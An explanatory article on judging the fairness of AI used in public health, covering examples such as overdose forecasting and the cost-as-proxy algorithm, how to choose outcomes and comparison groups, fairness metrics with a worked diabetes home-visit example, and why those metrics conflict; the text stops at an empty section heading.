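# Qualitative and quantitative ways to evaluate the fairness of AI in public health

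## AI in public health and the two ways of judging its fairness

Public health is the work of preventing disease and promoting health across whole populations. Government agencies do much of this work, which includes watching for outbreaks, preparing for epidemics, running screening programmes and deciding where to send staff and money. Some agencies now use artificial intelligence for parts of it, mostly machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Such a system can serve some people worse than others, for example by missing more of the disease in one district than in another or by steering a scarce service away from those who need it most. Evaluators have two broad ways to find out whether this is happening and whether it is unfair. They can compare numbers across groups, or they can reason about justice and study people's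 experience of the system.

### What health agencies use AI for

Surveillance is the continuous watch for signs of disease. In the United States, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) programme uses machine learning to analyse, in real time, the symptoms that emergency departments record and find patterns that may indicate an outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads an international system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), that gathers news and other public reports. According to the EIOS Newsletter, staff at Korea's disease control agency used EIOS to screen nearly 100,000 media articles between June and October 2023 and detected 425 events, eight of them an average of 20 days before official postings. These results predate an upgrade in October 2025 that, according to a later EIOS Newsletter, built AI into the system. The Korean assessment also identified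 a need for wider multilingual coverage. This is a matter of fairness because the system will detect an outbreak later if local media report it in a language the system handles poorly.

Health departments in Georgia use forecasts of norovirus, which sends more than 100,000 children to emergency departments each year. CDC's *Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence* describes how researchers at an Emory University centre produce these forecasts by combining conventional disease data with Twitter/X posts about the virus. Posts are inexpensive and quick to collect, but they leave out people who don't post. Pinto, Birdi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health*, a set of guidelines from an expert panel, warn that data from social media and internet searches tend to overrepresent people who are better off or live in cities.

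Agencies and communities also use AI to find people at risk. Tribal communities in the US Southwest use machine learning to help prevent suicides (Nicolaus, 2025, *Public health harnessing AI to boost research*). Health systems do similar work with their own patients. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues checked one such model at UC Davis Health in California and found that its ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients varied between demographic groups (*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model*).

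Rhode Island has an unusually well-documented example of AI used to allocate services. Researchers and the state health department built a model, PROVIDENT, that forecasts which neighbourhoods face the highest risk of fatal drug overdoses over the next six months. As Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, the model picks out a fifth of the state's neighbourhoods, in which at least 40% of overdoses then occur. An online map shows the forecasts to outreach organisations, which can use them to decide where to send workers and hand out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. In a randomised trial, the map showed the forecasts for only half of the towns. Skinner, Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing user engagement with an interactive mapping dashboard for overdose prevention*, found that users were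 between 1.0 times (no difference) and 2.4 times as likely to engage with a high-risk neighbourhood on the map when it was marked as high-risk.

Uses like these are still uncommon. ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026) reports a survey of US state and territorial health agencies in which 14% said they used AI for surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling, and about a third used no AI. The most common uses were administration and report writing. Only 11 agencies reported having an AI policy that covers bias. Many agencies will therefore have little practice evaluating such a system when they get their first one, and Pinto and colleagues write that they may also lack the staff and expertise to do it thoroughly.

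### How this differs from the care of one patient

Pinto and colleagues note that most ethical guidance on AI in health concerns the clinic. Overdose prevention shows why this guidance does not fully apply to public health. The trial protocol *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes an algorithm that identifies individual adults at elevated risk. In some of the practices, the doctor sees a flag in the patient's record at a visit, can talk to the patient, and may decide that the flag is wrong. The Rhode Island forecast concerns a neighbourhood, so there is no comparable visit at which to discuss the prediction. Residents of an area the model does not select may never learn that there was a decision they could contest.

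Scarce resources make the problem harder. If outreach teams can prioritise only a fifth of the neighbourhoods, each one added to the list keeps another off. An error that favours one group therefore deprives another group of a service, so an evaluator has to consider everyone who might have had a claim to that service, including people the system never flagged.

Disease rates also differ between groups, partly for unjust reasons. *Machine Learning in Population and Public Health* (Mhasawade, Zhao and Chunara, 2020) cites meta-analyses that attribute between 25% and 60% of annual US deaths to social factors, and notes large and growing gaps in life expectancy between American women with different incomes. Suppose a poor district has twice as much heart disease as a rich one, in part because of bad housing and dangerous work. A system that flags the same share of people in both districts is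 probably failing the poor one. An evaluator cannot dismiss the higher rate as an error in the data, but should not treat it as inevitable either.

### Fairness, health equity and two kinds of bias

Health equity is the aim that everyone has a fair chance of good health, which may require giving more to those with greater need. Mhasawade and colleagues treat it as the guiding principle of public health. Fairness, as the term is used in evaluating AI, is narrower and concerns how a particular system treats people. A fairness notion is an idea of what fair treatment is, such as equal detection of disease in every group. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) give examples of both fairness and health equity in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*. In their example of fairness, two patients with similar conditions get treatments that lead to similar outcomes, whatever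 their ethnicity. In their example of health equity, two people born with different health needs end up equally healthy.

A system can satisfy a fairness notion without improving equity. Suppose a model detects diabetes equally well in a rich and a poor district, and an agency sends the same leaflet to everyone the model flags. The poor district, which has more diabetes and fewer clinics, would remain as far behind as before. To promote equity, the agency could instead offer help there at a lower level of predicted risk, but some would call it unfair to treat two people with the same risk differently.

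"Bias" causes more confusion, because researchers in different fields use the word for different things. In statistics, it means systematic error, where estimates are consistently off in the same direction. Raza, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning*, point out that epidemiologists mean a distorted estimate of how a cause relates to a disease, which can result from how they recruited participants, took measurements or analysed the data. Machine learning researchers are usually concerned with predictions that are systematically less accurate for some groups. Liu and colleagues give the example of a pulse oximetry algorithm (used to measure blood oxygen through the skin) that works less well on darker skin.

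Societal bias is injustice in the world that the data come from, and even accurate records can reflect it. Pinto and colleagues discuss models that use health care spending as a proxy (a recorded stand-in) for health need. Where people spend less on care because they are poor, such a model will underestimate their need, even if every payment is recorded correctly. A better sensor would help with the oximeter, but better record-keeping would not fix the spending data, because the bias comes from differences in who could afford to see a doctor.

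### The numbers an evaluator compares

Many of these systems give each person or place a risk score and recommend action when the score is above a threshold. Once the true outcomes are known, each person or place falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the system recommended action and whether the predicted outcome occurred.

| | Has the condition | Does not have the condition |
|---|---|---|
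| **Flagged** | Correctly flagged | False alarm |
| **Not flagged** | Missed case | Correctly left unflagged |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition, calculated by dividing the number of people in the left-hand column by the number in the whole group. The detection rate, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. In an example from Raza and colleagues, a test misses 20 of 100 people with COVID-19, so its detection rate is 80%.

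The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags. Raza and colleagues imagine a programme that screens 1,000 people for skin cancer. Twenty have early signs of it, and the system wrongly flags 100 of the other 980, a false alarm rate of about 10%. How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. An unneeded offer of a check-up does little harm, but *Artificial Intelligence as a Core Public Health Competency* (2026) lists stigma among the main dangers of using AI to identify people at risk.

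Lowering the threshold means flagging more people, which tends to raise the detection rate and the false alarm rate together.

Predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It matters to someone who has just received a worrying letter, and it depends heavily on prevalence. Even if the skin cancer programme caught all 20 cases, it would have flagged 120 people, and only one in six of them would have the disease. In a group where the disease was rarer, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a lower predictive value.

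A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of the regions it gives a 30% risk of an influenza outbreak should have one. Calibration is measured on the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Raza and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that is well calibrated for cities but overestimates the risk in rural regions, where an agency relying on it would prepare for outbreaks that don't happen.

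All of these measures depend on outcomes being recorded correctly. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they often aren't, for instance because the quality of devices varies between institutions. If a system does not flag a sick woman and no doctor diagnoses her, she goes into the bottom right-hand box and the system's mistake counts as a success.

### Numbers, moral argument and fieldwork

In the quantitative approach, an evaluator computes such measures separately for each group and compares them. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex, income or district. A fairness metric is a number that measures how far a system meets a given notion of fairness. A simple example is the gap between two groups' detection rates. Most technical research compares groups. Of the 467 papers on clinical AI fairness that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 93.1% did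 so, while 4.3% examined whether a system treats similar individuals alike. Their review covered techniques for detecting, measuring and reducing bias, so these figures describe quantitative research and don't indicate how often evaluators use interviews.

"Qualitative" can refer to ethical analysis or qualitative research, which are easily confused. Ethical analysis is reasoning from moral principles and cases to a judgement about what is fair. Qualitative research is the systematic study of experience, meaning and practice through interviews, observation and documents, and it shows how people live with a system. Neither can replace the other. Interviews may establish that residents resent a forecast without settling whether it wrongs them, and a careful argument about justice may rest on a false picture of what staff do with the forecast.

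Someone evaluating the fairness of the Rhode Island map quantitatively might start with the overdoses that occur outside the flagged neighbourhoods, which could be as many as 60% of the total, and check whether some groups are missed more than others. For example, they might compare the share of overdoses that the flagged neighbourhoods contain among Black and white residents, or among rural and urban residents.

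Even if the shares turn out equal, it remains open whether outreach should go where the model predicts the most deaths. One could argue that every life counts the same and teams should go wherever they can save the most, or that the poorest neighbourhoods should take priority, even if that means saving fewer lives elsewhere. Both this dispute and the question of who may see the map call for ethical analysis. Gray and colleagues report that everyone with access signed an agreement not to share the information with law enforcement, because the project team did not want the forecasts to be used for policing or profiling.

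Fieldwork is needed to find out whether the map changes anything in practice. In 2022 Gray and colleagues held three focus groups with 15 staff of outreach organisations. One participant had used the map to get a sense of unfamiliar places before going there. Others trusted their own years in the field and what clients told them more than any map. Participants also described short staffing and burnout, which left little capacity for a new tool. This matters for fairness because a forecast that is equally accurate for every group does not help residents if nobody acts on it. But the participants were all staff, from three organisations in one small state, and the study was not designed to find out what people in neighbourhoods the model does not select think of the forecasts.

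### Where the call for both comes from

Raza and colleagues call for studying both qualitative and quantitative approaches in public health specifically. They searched six databases for English-language work published between 2008 and 2023 and included 72 articles. From these they compiled a list of metrics and sorted biases into eight groups, ranging from unrepresentative data to models that go out of date as diseases change. They advise choosing metrics according to the use, since surveillance, outbreak control and resource allocation have different requirements. They also note that population data often lack people's income, race or gender.

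In a few lines on future directions, Raza and colleagues describe a "pressing need" to cover qualitative fairness methods as well as quantitative ones. They also ask for a broader range of ethical considerations and for detailed case studies. These are recommendations rather than findings, because the review excluded studies that did not focus on fairness metrics. Its 72 articles were therefore unlikely to show what interviews or moral argument add.

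Raza and colleagues' list of biases is arguably the better evidence. It includes automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely on a system at the expense of their own judgement, and cultural misconceptions, as when a telehealth system misreads symptoms that patients describe in culturally specific terms. The metrics they list assess a model's predictions or count who is in the data, so none would show that a nurse has stopped checking the system's output. However, they do not specify which qualitative methods to use, or what an evaluator should do when interviews and metrics conflict.

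## Setting the question: the decision, the groups and the outcome

An evaluator can calculate a fairness metric without error and still learn nothing about fairness, because the metric compares the wrong groups or scores the system against the wrong outcome. The first step is therefore to write down, in this order:

1. the decision that the system informs
2. the benefit or burden that the decision distributes
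3. the people it affects, including those the system never flags
4. the groups to compare
5. the outcome that counts.

For the Rhode Island overdose map, the first four entries are straightforward: where outreach workers go, the visits and naloxone they provide, everyone in the state at risk of an overdose, and groups such as rural and urban residents. The outcome is harder to choose because the model forecasts fatal overdoses, while an outreach team may care more about the deaths it could have prevented. These can differ where people use drugs alone, with nobody there to give naloxone.

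### The decision and what it distributes

An evaluator may have to ask around to find out what decision a system informs. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide to auditing health algorithms, recommend open-ended conversations with clinicians, managers, engineers and patients, since some staff don't think of the tool they use as an algorithm. In their worked example, a team lead describes a product as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention. The evaluator has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts each patient's medical spending over the next year.

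The same number can bring a benefit in one decision and a burden in another. For decades, lung function tests adjusted their results by race. In 2023 the European and American professional societies endorsed equations that leave race out. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that the change would double the number of Black adults eligible for compensation for lung impairment. It also reports a study of American surgeons, in which the change cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53% in hypothetical cases. The new equations give Black patients lower readings, which help those claiming compensation but can count against those who need an operation, so whether the equations are fairer depends on the decision.

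The decision also affects which mistakes matter most. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment requires few resources and staff can revise it, so Obermeyer and colleagues worry mainly about critical cases that a triage tool misses. In a programme with few places, a patient selected by mistake takes a place from someone else.

### A test case: cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known example of a badly chosen outcome comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They examined an algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex health needs extra attention to try to prevent later emergencies. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed the algorithm, according to a statement by US senator Wyden (2024). Health systems used it for some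 100 million people, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes an algorithm that gave each patient a risk score by predicting their future health care costs, which served as a proxy for health need. The algorithm automatically identified patients in the 97th percentile and above for the programme, and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's input.

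The researchers had insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large health system, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for both groups and its scores looked fair when judged by cost. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health and found that, at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

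Both results can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients who cost $5,000 were on average sicker than white patients who cost the same. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues attribute this partly to poorer insurance and a lack of transport to hospital, and cite evidence that doctors recommended less care for Black patients. The algorithm had no information on race or income, but it was still biased because it had learned to predict spending, which was already unequal.

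The study's most quoted figures are that Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically selected and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The researchers calculated the second figure with a simulation. As NIHCM explains, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The 46.5% therefore depends on a particular notion of fairness, that people at the cut-off should be equally sick whatever their race.

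In a separate exercise, the developer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to replace the proxy with a combination of costs and chronic conditions. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had a total of nearly 50,000 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new version cut this excess by 84%, to fewer than 8,000 (Chicago Booth gives 86%). According to Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, which Obermeyer co-wrote, adjusting the target almost doubled the number of Black patients selected, a large change but smaller than the one in the simulation.

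There was some reason to use cost, since sicker people tend to cost more. If the programme's only purpose had been to save money, a forecast of spending would have been much closer to what it needed. But health systems used the scores as a guide to who needed help, and the scores were unfair for that purpose.

A count of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge this and report that when they repeated the comparison with laboratory results and other measurements, such as blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure, Black patients were sicker on most of them. If barriers to care also left more illness undiagnosed among Black patients, the real gap was wider than the measured one. A harder problem is that none of these measures identifies the patients whom extra attention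 would help most, who are not necessarily the sickest.

In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms he had studied were still in use. He added that many products that predict costs were still described as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", and that poorer, rural and less-educated patients lose out in the same way. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), he discusses how far the industry has come since his study.

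### Choosing the outcome

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues use "ideal target" for what a system should predict and "actual target" for what it does predict. After working with dozens of organisations, they believe that a mismatch between the two is a far more common source of bias than unrepresentative data. They base this on their experience as auditors rather than on a count of cases, but their examples come from many parts of health care.

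| Decision | Ideal target | Actual target | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to see first in an emergency department | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Patients on whom hospitals spend less because of race or insurance |
| Where a patient goes after hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Patients with too little money to manage at home |
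| How to schedule clinic appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Patients who face barriers to getting there |
| How severe a patient's knee arthritis is | Actual severity | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Patients whose causes of pain radiologists miss |

Sometimes a model has the right outcome to predict, but that outcome is poorly recorded. Zink, Morriss and colleagues (2023), in *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, give the example of diabetes in insurance claims, where the disease appears only if the person saw a doctor and the doctor entered the code. A model trained on these claims predicts who will have a recorded diagnosis, so people with little access to care look healthier than they are. The same could happen in disease surveillance if an agency counts laboratory-confirmed cases and one district has few places to get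 tested.

Earlier care can also distort the outcome. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) describes a 1990s study in which an algorithm predicted which pneumonia patients would die within 30 days, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. It rated people with asthma as low-risk and suitable to send home, the opposite of what an experienced doctor would advise. Fletcher and colleagues attribute this to these patients knowing the signs of breathing trouble and seeking care sooner, which improved their odds. The records correctly showed fewer deaths among them, but the algorithm was predicting death under existing patterns of care, when the hospital needed to know who was severely ill. Fletcher and colleagues think a conversation with a lung specialist might have prevented this mistake.

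An evaluator can test a proposed outcome by calculation. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues suggest ranking people by their score, dividing them into bands such as tenths, and plotting each group's average on the ideal target within each band. If people with the same score have the same need, the groups' lines will roughly coincide. If one group's line is higher, its members have to be sicker to get the same score. The evaluator can then run a statistical test at the threshold used to make the decision.

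Software can also help people choose between candidate outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool that compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients. But people had to think of these outcomes and record them first. If cost is the only outcome considered, it will probably pass an audit. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, since it reliably measures how much care people use.

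Alternative outcome measures come from knowledge of the setting. For their audit of emergency triage, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes available in the hospital's records. Measured against this standard, the existing triage system detected critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

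### Choosing the groups

An evaluator can start with the categories that the law protects, which in the United States include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and disability. Researchers tend to use only a few of them. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of group fairness in health care AI. Of these, 67% compared the sexes and 64% racial or ethnic groups, but only 7% compared people by income. None considered disability or how well patients spoke English.

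Other divisions may matter more locally, such as caste in South Asia, or language and the urban-rural divide in parts of Africa. Interviews are one way to identify them. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups that might be at risk. For a tool that predicts whether laboratory tests are worth repeating, clinicians worried about patients on dialysis or blood thinners, whose results can change quickly. For a tool that predicts which patients are likely to return to hospital, participants named people with unstable housing and people with limited English, who may misunderstand discharge instructions and take their medicines incorrectly.

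These are informed suspicions from one institution, and interviews alone can neither establish nor rule out that the tools serve those groups worse. One clinician couldn't think of any way the laboratory tool would be inequitable for racial minorities, but an evaluator should still compare its performance across racial groups. Metrics can also miss problems if evaluators don't choose the right groups. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a breast cancer screening system cleared by the US regulator performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain types of image and tumour.

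Most of these studies use racial categories, which are less reliable than they seem. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review of 60 papers from a conference on fairness in computing. The review found 14 different racial classifications, none of which matched the US census. Researchers often used whatever categories their dataset contained, or merged them into two, such as white and non-white, because their method required two groups. Mahamadou and colleagues also cite research that found small changes in the definitions can double a measured disparity. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the comparison with different groupings, but the results will not show which grouping is right. The right grouping depends on who assigned the categories and which people in the area face similar treatment.

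An evaluation can compare racial groups without assuming that they differ biologically. Horsfall and colleagues describe race as a social and political category, and a poor proxy for both genetic variation and living conditions. As an example of the harm that the biological view can do, they describe a kidney function formula that raised Black patients' results by about 16% on the theory that they had more muscle. This adjustment delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

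Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can hide differences that appear when two attributes are combined. Suppose a screening system finds 90% of cases among rural men and urban women, but only 60% among rural women and urban men, and each of these four groups has 100 cases. The detection rate is then 75% for men, women, rural residents and urban residents. Comparing by sex alone or by place of residence alone shows no difference, although the system misses four times as many cases among rural women as among rural men. One of the Stanford groups was defined by a combination of attributes. A developer pointed out that a heart tracing that would suggest disease in someone of northern European descent can be normal in a young Black athlete.

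No evaluator can check every combination of characteristics, because the groups become too small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three income levels make 120 groups. A dataset of 6,000 people would have an average of 50 people in each group, and if 5% have the disease, each group would have about two or three cases. Missing a single case would then change a group's detection rate by a third or more. Interviews and earlier research can help an evaluator choose the few combinations where there is reason to expect problems.

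Some people are in the data without a group label. If an agency has not recorded race, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues suggest estimating it from surnames and addresses. This method is meant for comparing groups and is much less safe for classifying individuals. Other people are missing from the data altogether. Zink and colleagues note that even large national claims datasets cover only those who use the health system. Comparing the dataset with a census may show that a district is underrepresented, but people without a fixed address may be missing from both. An evaluator is more likely to learn about them from outreach workers or from the people themselves.

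### Signs of a badly set question

Several warning signs should send an evaluator back to the beginning, even if the metrics look good:

- The outcome depends on access to care, as costs, diagnoses and hospital visits all do.
- Staff say that the system predicts "risk" or "need", but nobody can name the recorded variable behind the word.
- People who know the work find the ranking strange, as a lung specialist would have done with the asthma patients.
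- Nobody can describe what happens differently to a person or neighbourhood after the system flags it.
- The evaluator is comparing certain groups only because the dataset has a column for them, or has put many different people together as "other".
- A community that the agency serves hardly appears in the data.
- The audit found no gap between groups, but the only outcome it tested was the one the developer had chosen.

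## Computing and reading the fairness metrics

Once an evaluator has settled the decision, the groups and the outcome, computing the metrics takes little more than counting and division. Software packages such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas can do much of it, according to *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026). Interpreting the results is harder because many metrics go by several names, and two metrics that both seem sensible can support opposite decisions. Health staff who are new to the vocabulary can use the plain-language glossary in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), which was written with three clinicians and three people with type 2 diabetes.

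### An invented example: home visits to find diabetes

Suppose a city can pay for 3,000 home visits to find people with undiagnosed diabetes. Districts A and B each have 10,000 residents, and 1,000 people in A and 2,000 in B have the undiagnosed disease. A model gives every resident a risk score, and nurses visit and test the residents with the highest scores in each district. The city initially plans 1,200 visits in A and 1,800 in B.

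| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10% | 2,000 of 10,000 = 20% |
| Visits | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Cases found | 600 | 1,200 |
| Cases missed | 400 | 800 |
| Visits to people without diabetes | 600 | 600 |
| Detection rate | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 1,200 of 2,000 = 60% |
| Predictive value | 600 of 1,200 = 50% | 1,200 of 1,800 = 67% |
| False alarm rate | 600 of 9,000 = 6.7% | 600 of 8,000 = 7.5% |

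The city could also split the visits equally, or send still more of them to B. The next table compares the three plans.

| Plan | Visits (A / B) | Detection rate (A / B) | Missed cases (A / B) | Total found | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 1,500 / 1,500 | 67.5% / 52.5% | 325 / 950 | 1,725 | 1,275 |
| Equal detection | 1,200 / 1,800 | 60% / 60% | 400 / 800 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
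| Most cases | 900 / 2,100 | 51% / 66.8% | 490 / 665 | 1,845 | 1,155 |

Each plan is fair in some respect. The equal-visits plan gives both districts the same service. The equal-detection plan gives a person with diabetes the same chance of a visit in either district, although the model still misses twice as many people in B. The most-cases plan finds more people than the other two.

The equal detection plan finds fewer cases than the city could find with the same number of visits, which the detection rates alone do not show. Under the plan, nurses visit 300 people in A, of whom 30% have diabetes, and pass over 300 people in B, of whom 45% have it. Moving those 300 visits from A to B would lose 90 cases in A and gain 135 in B, for a net gain of 45.

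### Comparing who gets flagged

The simplest metrics compare shares of people. In the formulas below, P stands for a share and the vertical bar means "among", so P(flagged | A) is the share of people in district A whom the model flags for a visit.

**Statistical parity** holds when P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B). The metric is the difference between the two shares, which is zero for the equal visits plan (15% in each district) and six percentage points for the equal detection plan (12% and 18%). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may require equal proportions. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is rarely used in health because diseases are often more common in some groups than in others. Its practical advantage is that an evaluator can compute it without knowing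 who turned out to be ill.

A variant called conditional statistical parity compares people who share characteristics that can legitimately affect the prediction. The city could check whether the model flags 60-year-olds with the same weight and family history equally often in both districts. If the rates differ, something other than those risk factors is affecting the scores.

**Equal opportunity** holds when P(flagged | case, A) = P(flagged | case, B), meaning that the detection rate is the same in both groups. Evaluators tend to use it when a missed case does the most harm. Gao and colleagues describe a study of chest X-ray models that wrongly classified patients as healthy more often in underserved groups, such as Hispanic women, which could have delayed their treatment. Equal detection may require different rules for different groups. Chakradeo and colleagues cite American research finding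 that breast screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black women than for white women to achieve similar detection rates.

Equalised odds is stricter, requiring equal false alarm rates as well as equal detection rates. Gao and colleagues give the example of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where missed cases leave patients without proper monitoring and false alarms lead to unnecessary tests. The equal detection plan comes close to equalised odds, since its false alarm rates differ by less than one percentage point.

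**Equal predictive value**, or predictive parity, holds when P(case | flagged, A) = P(case | flagged, B). It matters most when being flagged is a burden or when each intervention is expensive. For example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital could have a lower predictive value for older people, who would then receive more unnecessary interventions. Under the equal detection plan, 50% of visits in A find a case, compared with 67% in B. The most cases plan narrows this gap to 57% and 64%, but the detection rate in A falls to 51%. The city would have to take even more visits away from A to close the gap in predictive value completely.

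### Comparing the scores themselves

Other metrics use the risk scores directly, without a threshold.

**Calibration by group** holds when P(case | score = s, A) = P(case | score = s, B) = s for every score s, meaning that predicted risks match observed rates in each district. This matters when a guideline ties treatment to a fixed level of risk, because a model that underestimates risk in one group will leave some of its members below the treatment threshold. Analysts usually check calibration by plotting predicted risk against the observed frequency of the outcome for each group. They can also summarize the plot with the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting people into bands of similar risk and averaging the sizes of the gaps between predicted and observed rates. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bands, and it doesn't show whether the model overestimates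 or underestimates risk.

**Parity in AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares how well the model ranks people within each group. Within a district, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with diabetes a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1. Parity holds when the AUROC is the same in every group.

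AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can be equal across groups that the model treats very differently. Suppose a fault halved every score in district B. B's residents would stay in the same order, so B's AUROC would not change. But if the city visited everyone above a single threshold, many people in B would lose their visit. Groups with similar AUROCs can also have very different outcome rates. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports AUROCs of 0.809 and 0.815 in two age groups for a model that predicts hospital admission from the emergency department, although the hospital admitted 56% of patients aged 65 or over and only 31% of younger ones.

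### Why the metrics conflict

No plan in the example gives both districts the same detection rate, false alarm rate and predictive value. A better model could reduce the differences, but removing them is arithmetically impossible unless the model makes no false alarms.

Let p be the prevalence in a group of N people, and PPV the predictive value.

1. The group has p × N cases, so the model correctly flags detection rate × p × N people.
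2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. With a predictive value of 50% there is one false alarm per correct flag, and with 67% there is half a false alarm.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms. Dividing it by the number of people without the condition, (1 − p) × N, gives the false alarm rate.

The result is an equation that Chouldechova published in a slightly different form:

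false alarm rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × detection rate

For district A this gives 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7%, and for district B 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.5%, as in the first table. If the city required a detection rate and predictive value of 60% in both districts, the false alarm rate would have to be 4.4% in A and 10% in B. When prevalence differs, at least one of these three measures must differ too, unless the model's flags are always right, because then its false alarm rate is zero everywhere.

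Chouldechova derived this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive values could not also have equal error rates.

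The same pattern appears in health data. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models in predicting 72-h emergency department unscheduled return visits* describes a model that detected 83% of returning patients aged 18 to 40 and 81% of those aged 41 to 65. Its predictive value was 26% in the younger group and 37% in the older one, where returns were twice as common.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They considered three requirements: the scores are calibrated in each group, ill people have the same average score in every group, and so do healthy people. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or prevalence is the same in every group. The diabetes example suggests why. A calibrated model's average score must be 10% in A and 20% in B.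 Since the model cannot tell exactly who is ill, some of the extra risk in B ends up in the scores of healthy residents.

Equal prevalence makes it possible to meet all three conditions but does not guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet them, but it would be useless for choosing whom to visit. The theorem also covers scores that people assign by judgement, so replacing the model with nurses would not avoid the conflict.

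Gao and colleagues point out that several criteria can hold together if an agency accepts small differences between groups. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if it is close to perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. In a city where one district has twice as much diabetes as the other, the agency would have to accept large differences. An evaluator therefore has to decide which differences matter most, a choice that can't be derived from the equation.

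Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value, although both concern how far a prediction can be trusted. Suppose the city visited everyone with a score above 30%. District B would probably have more residents with scores of 60% or 70%, so a larger share of its visits would find a case, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated in both districts.

### Looking after the group that does worst

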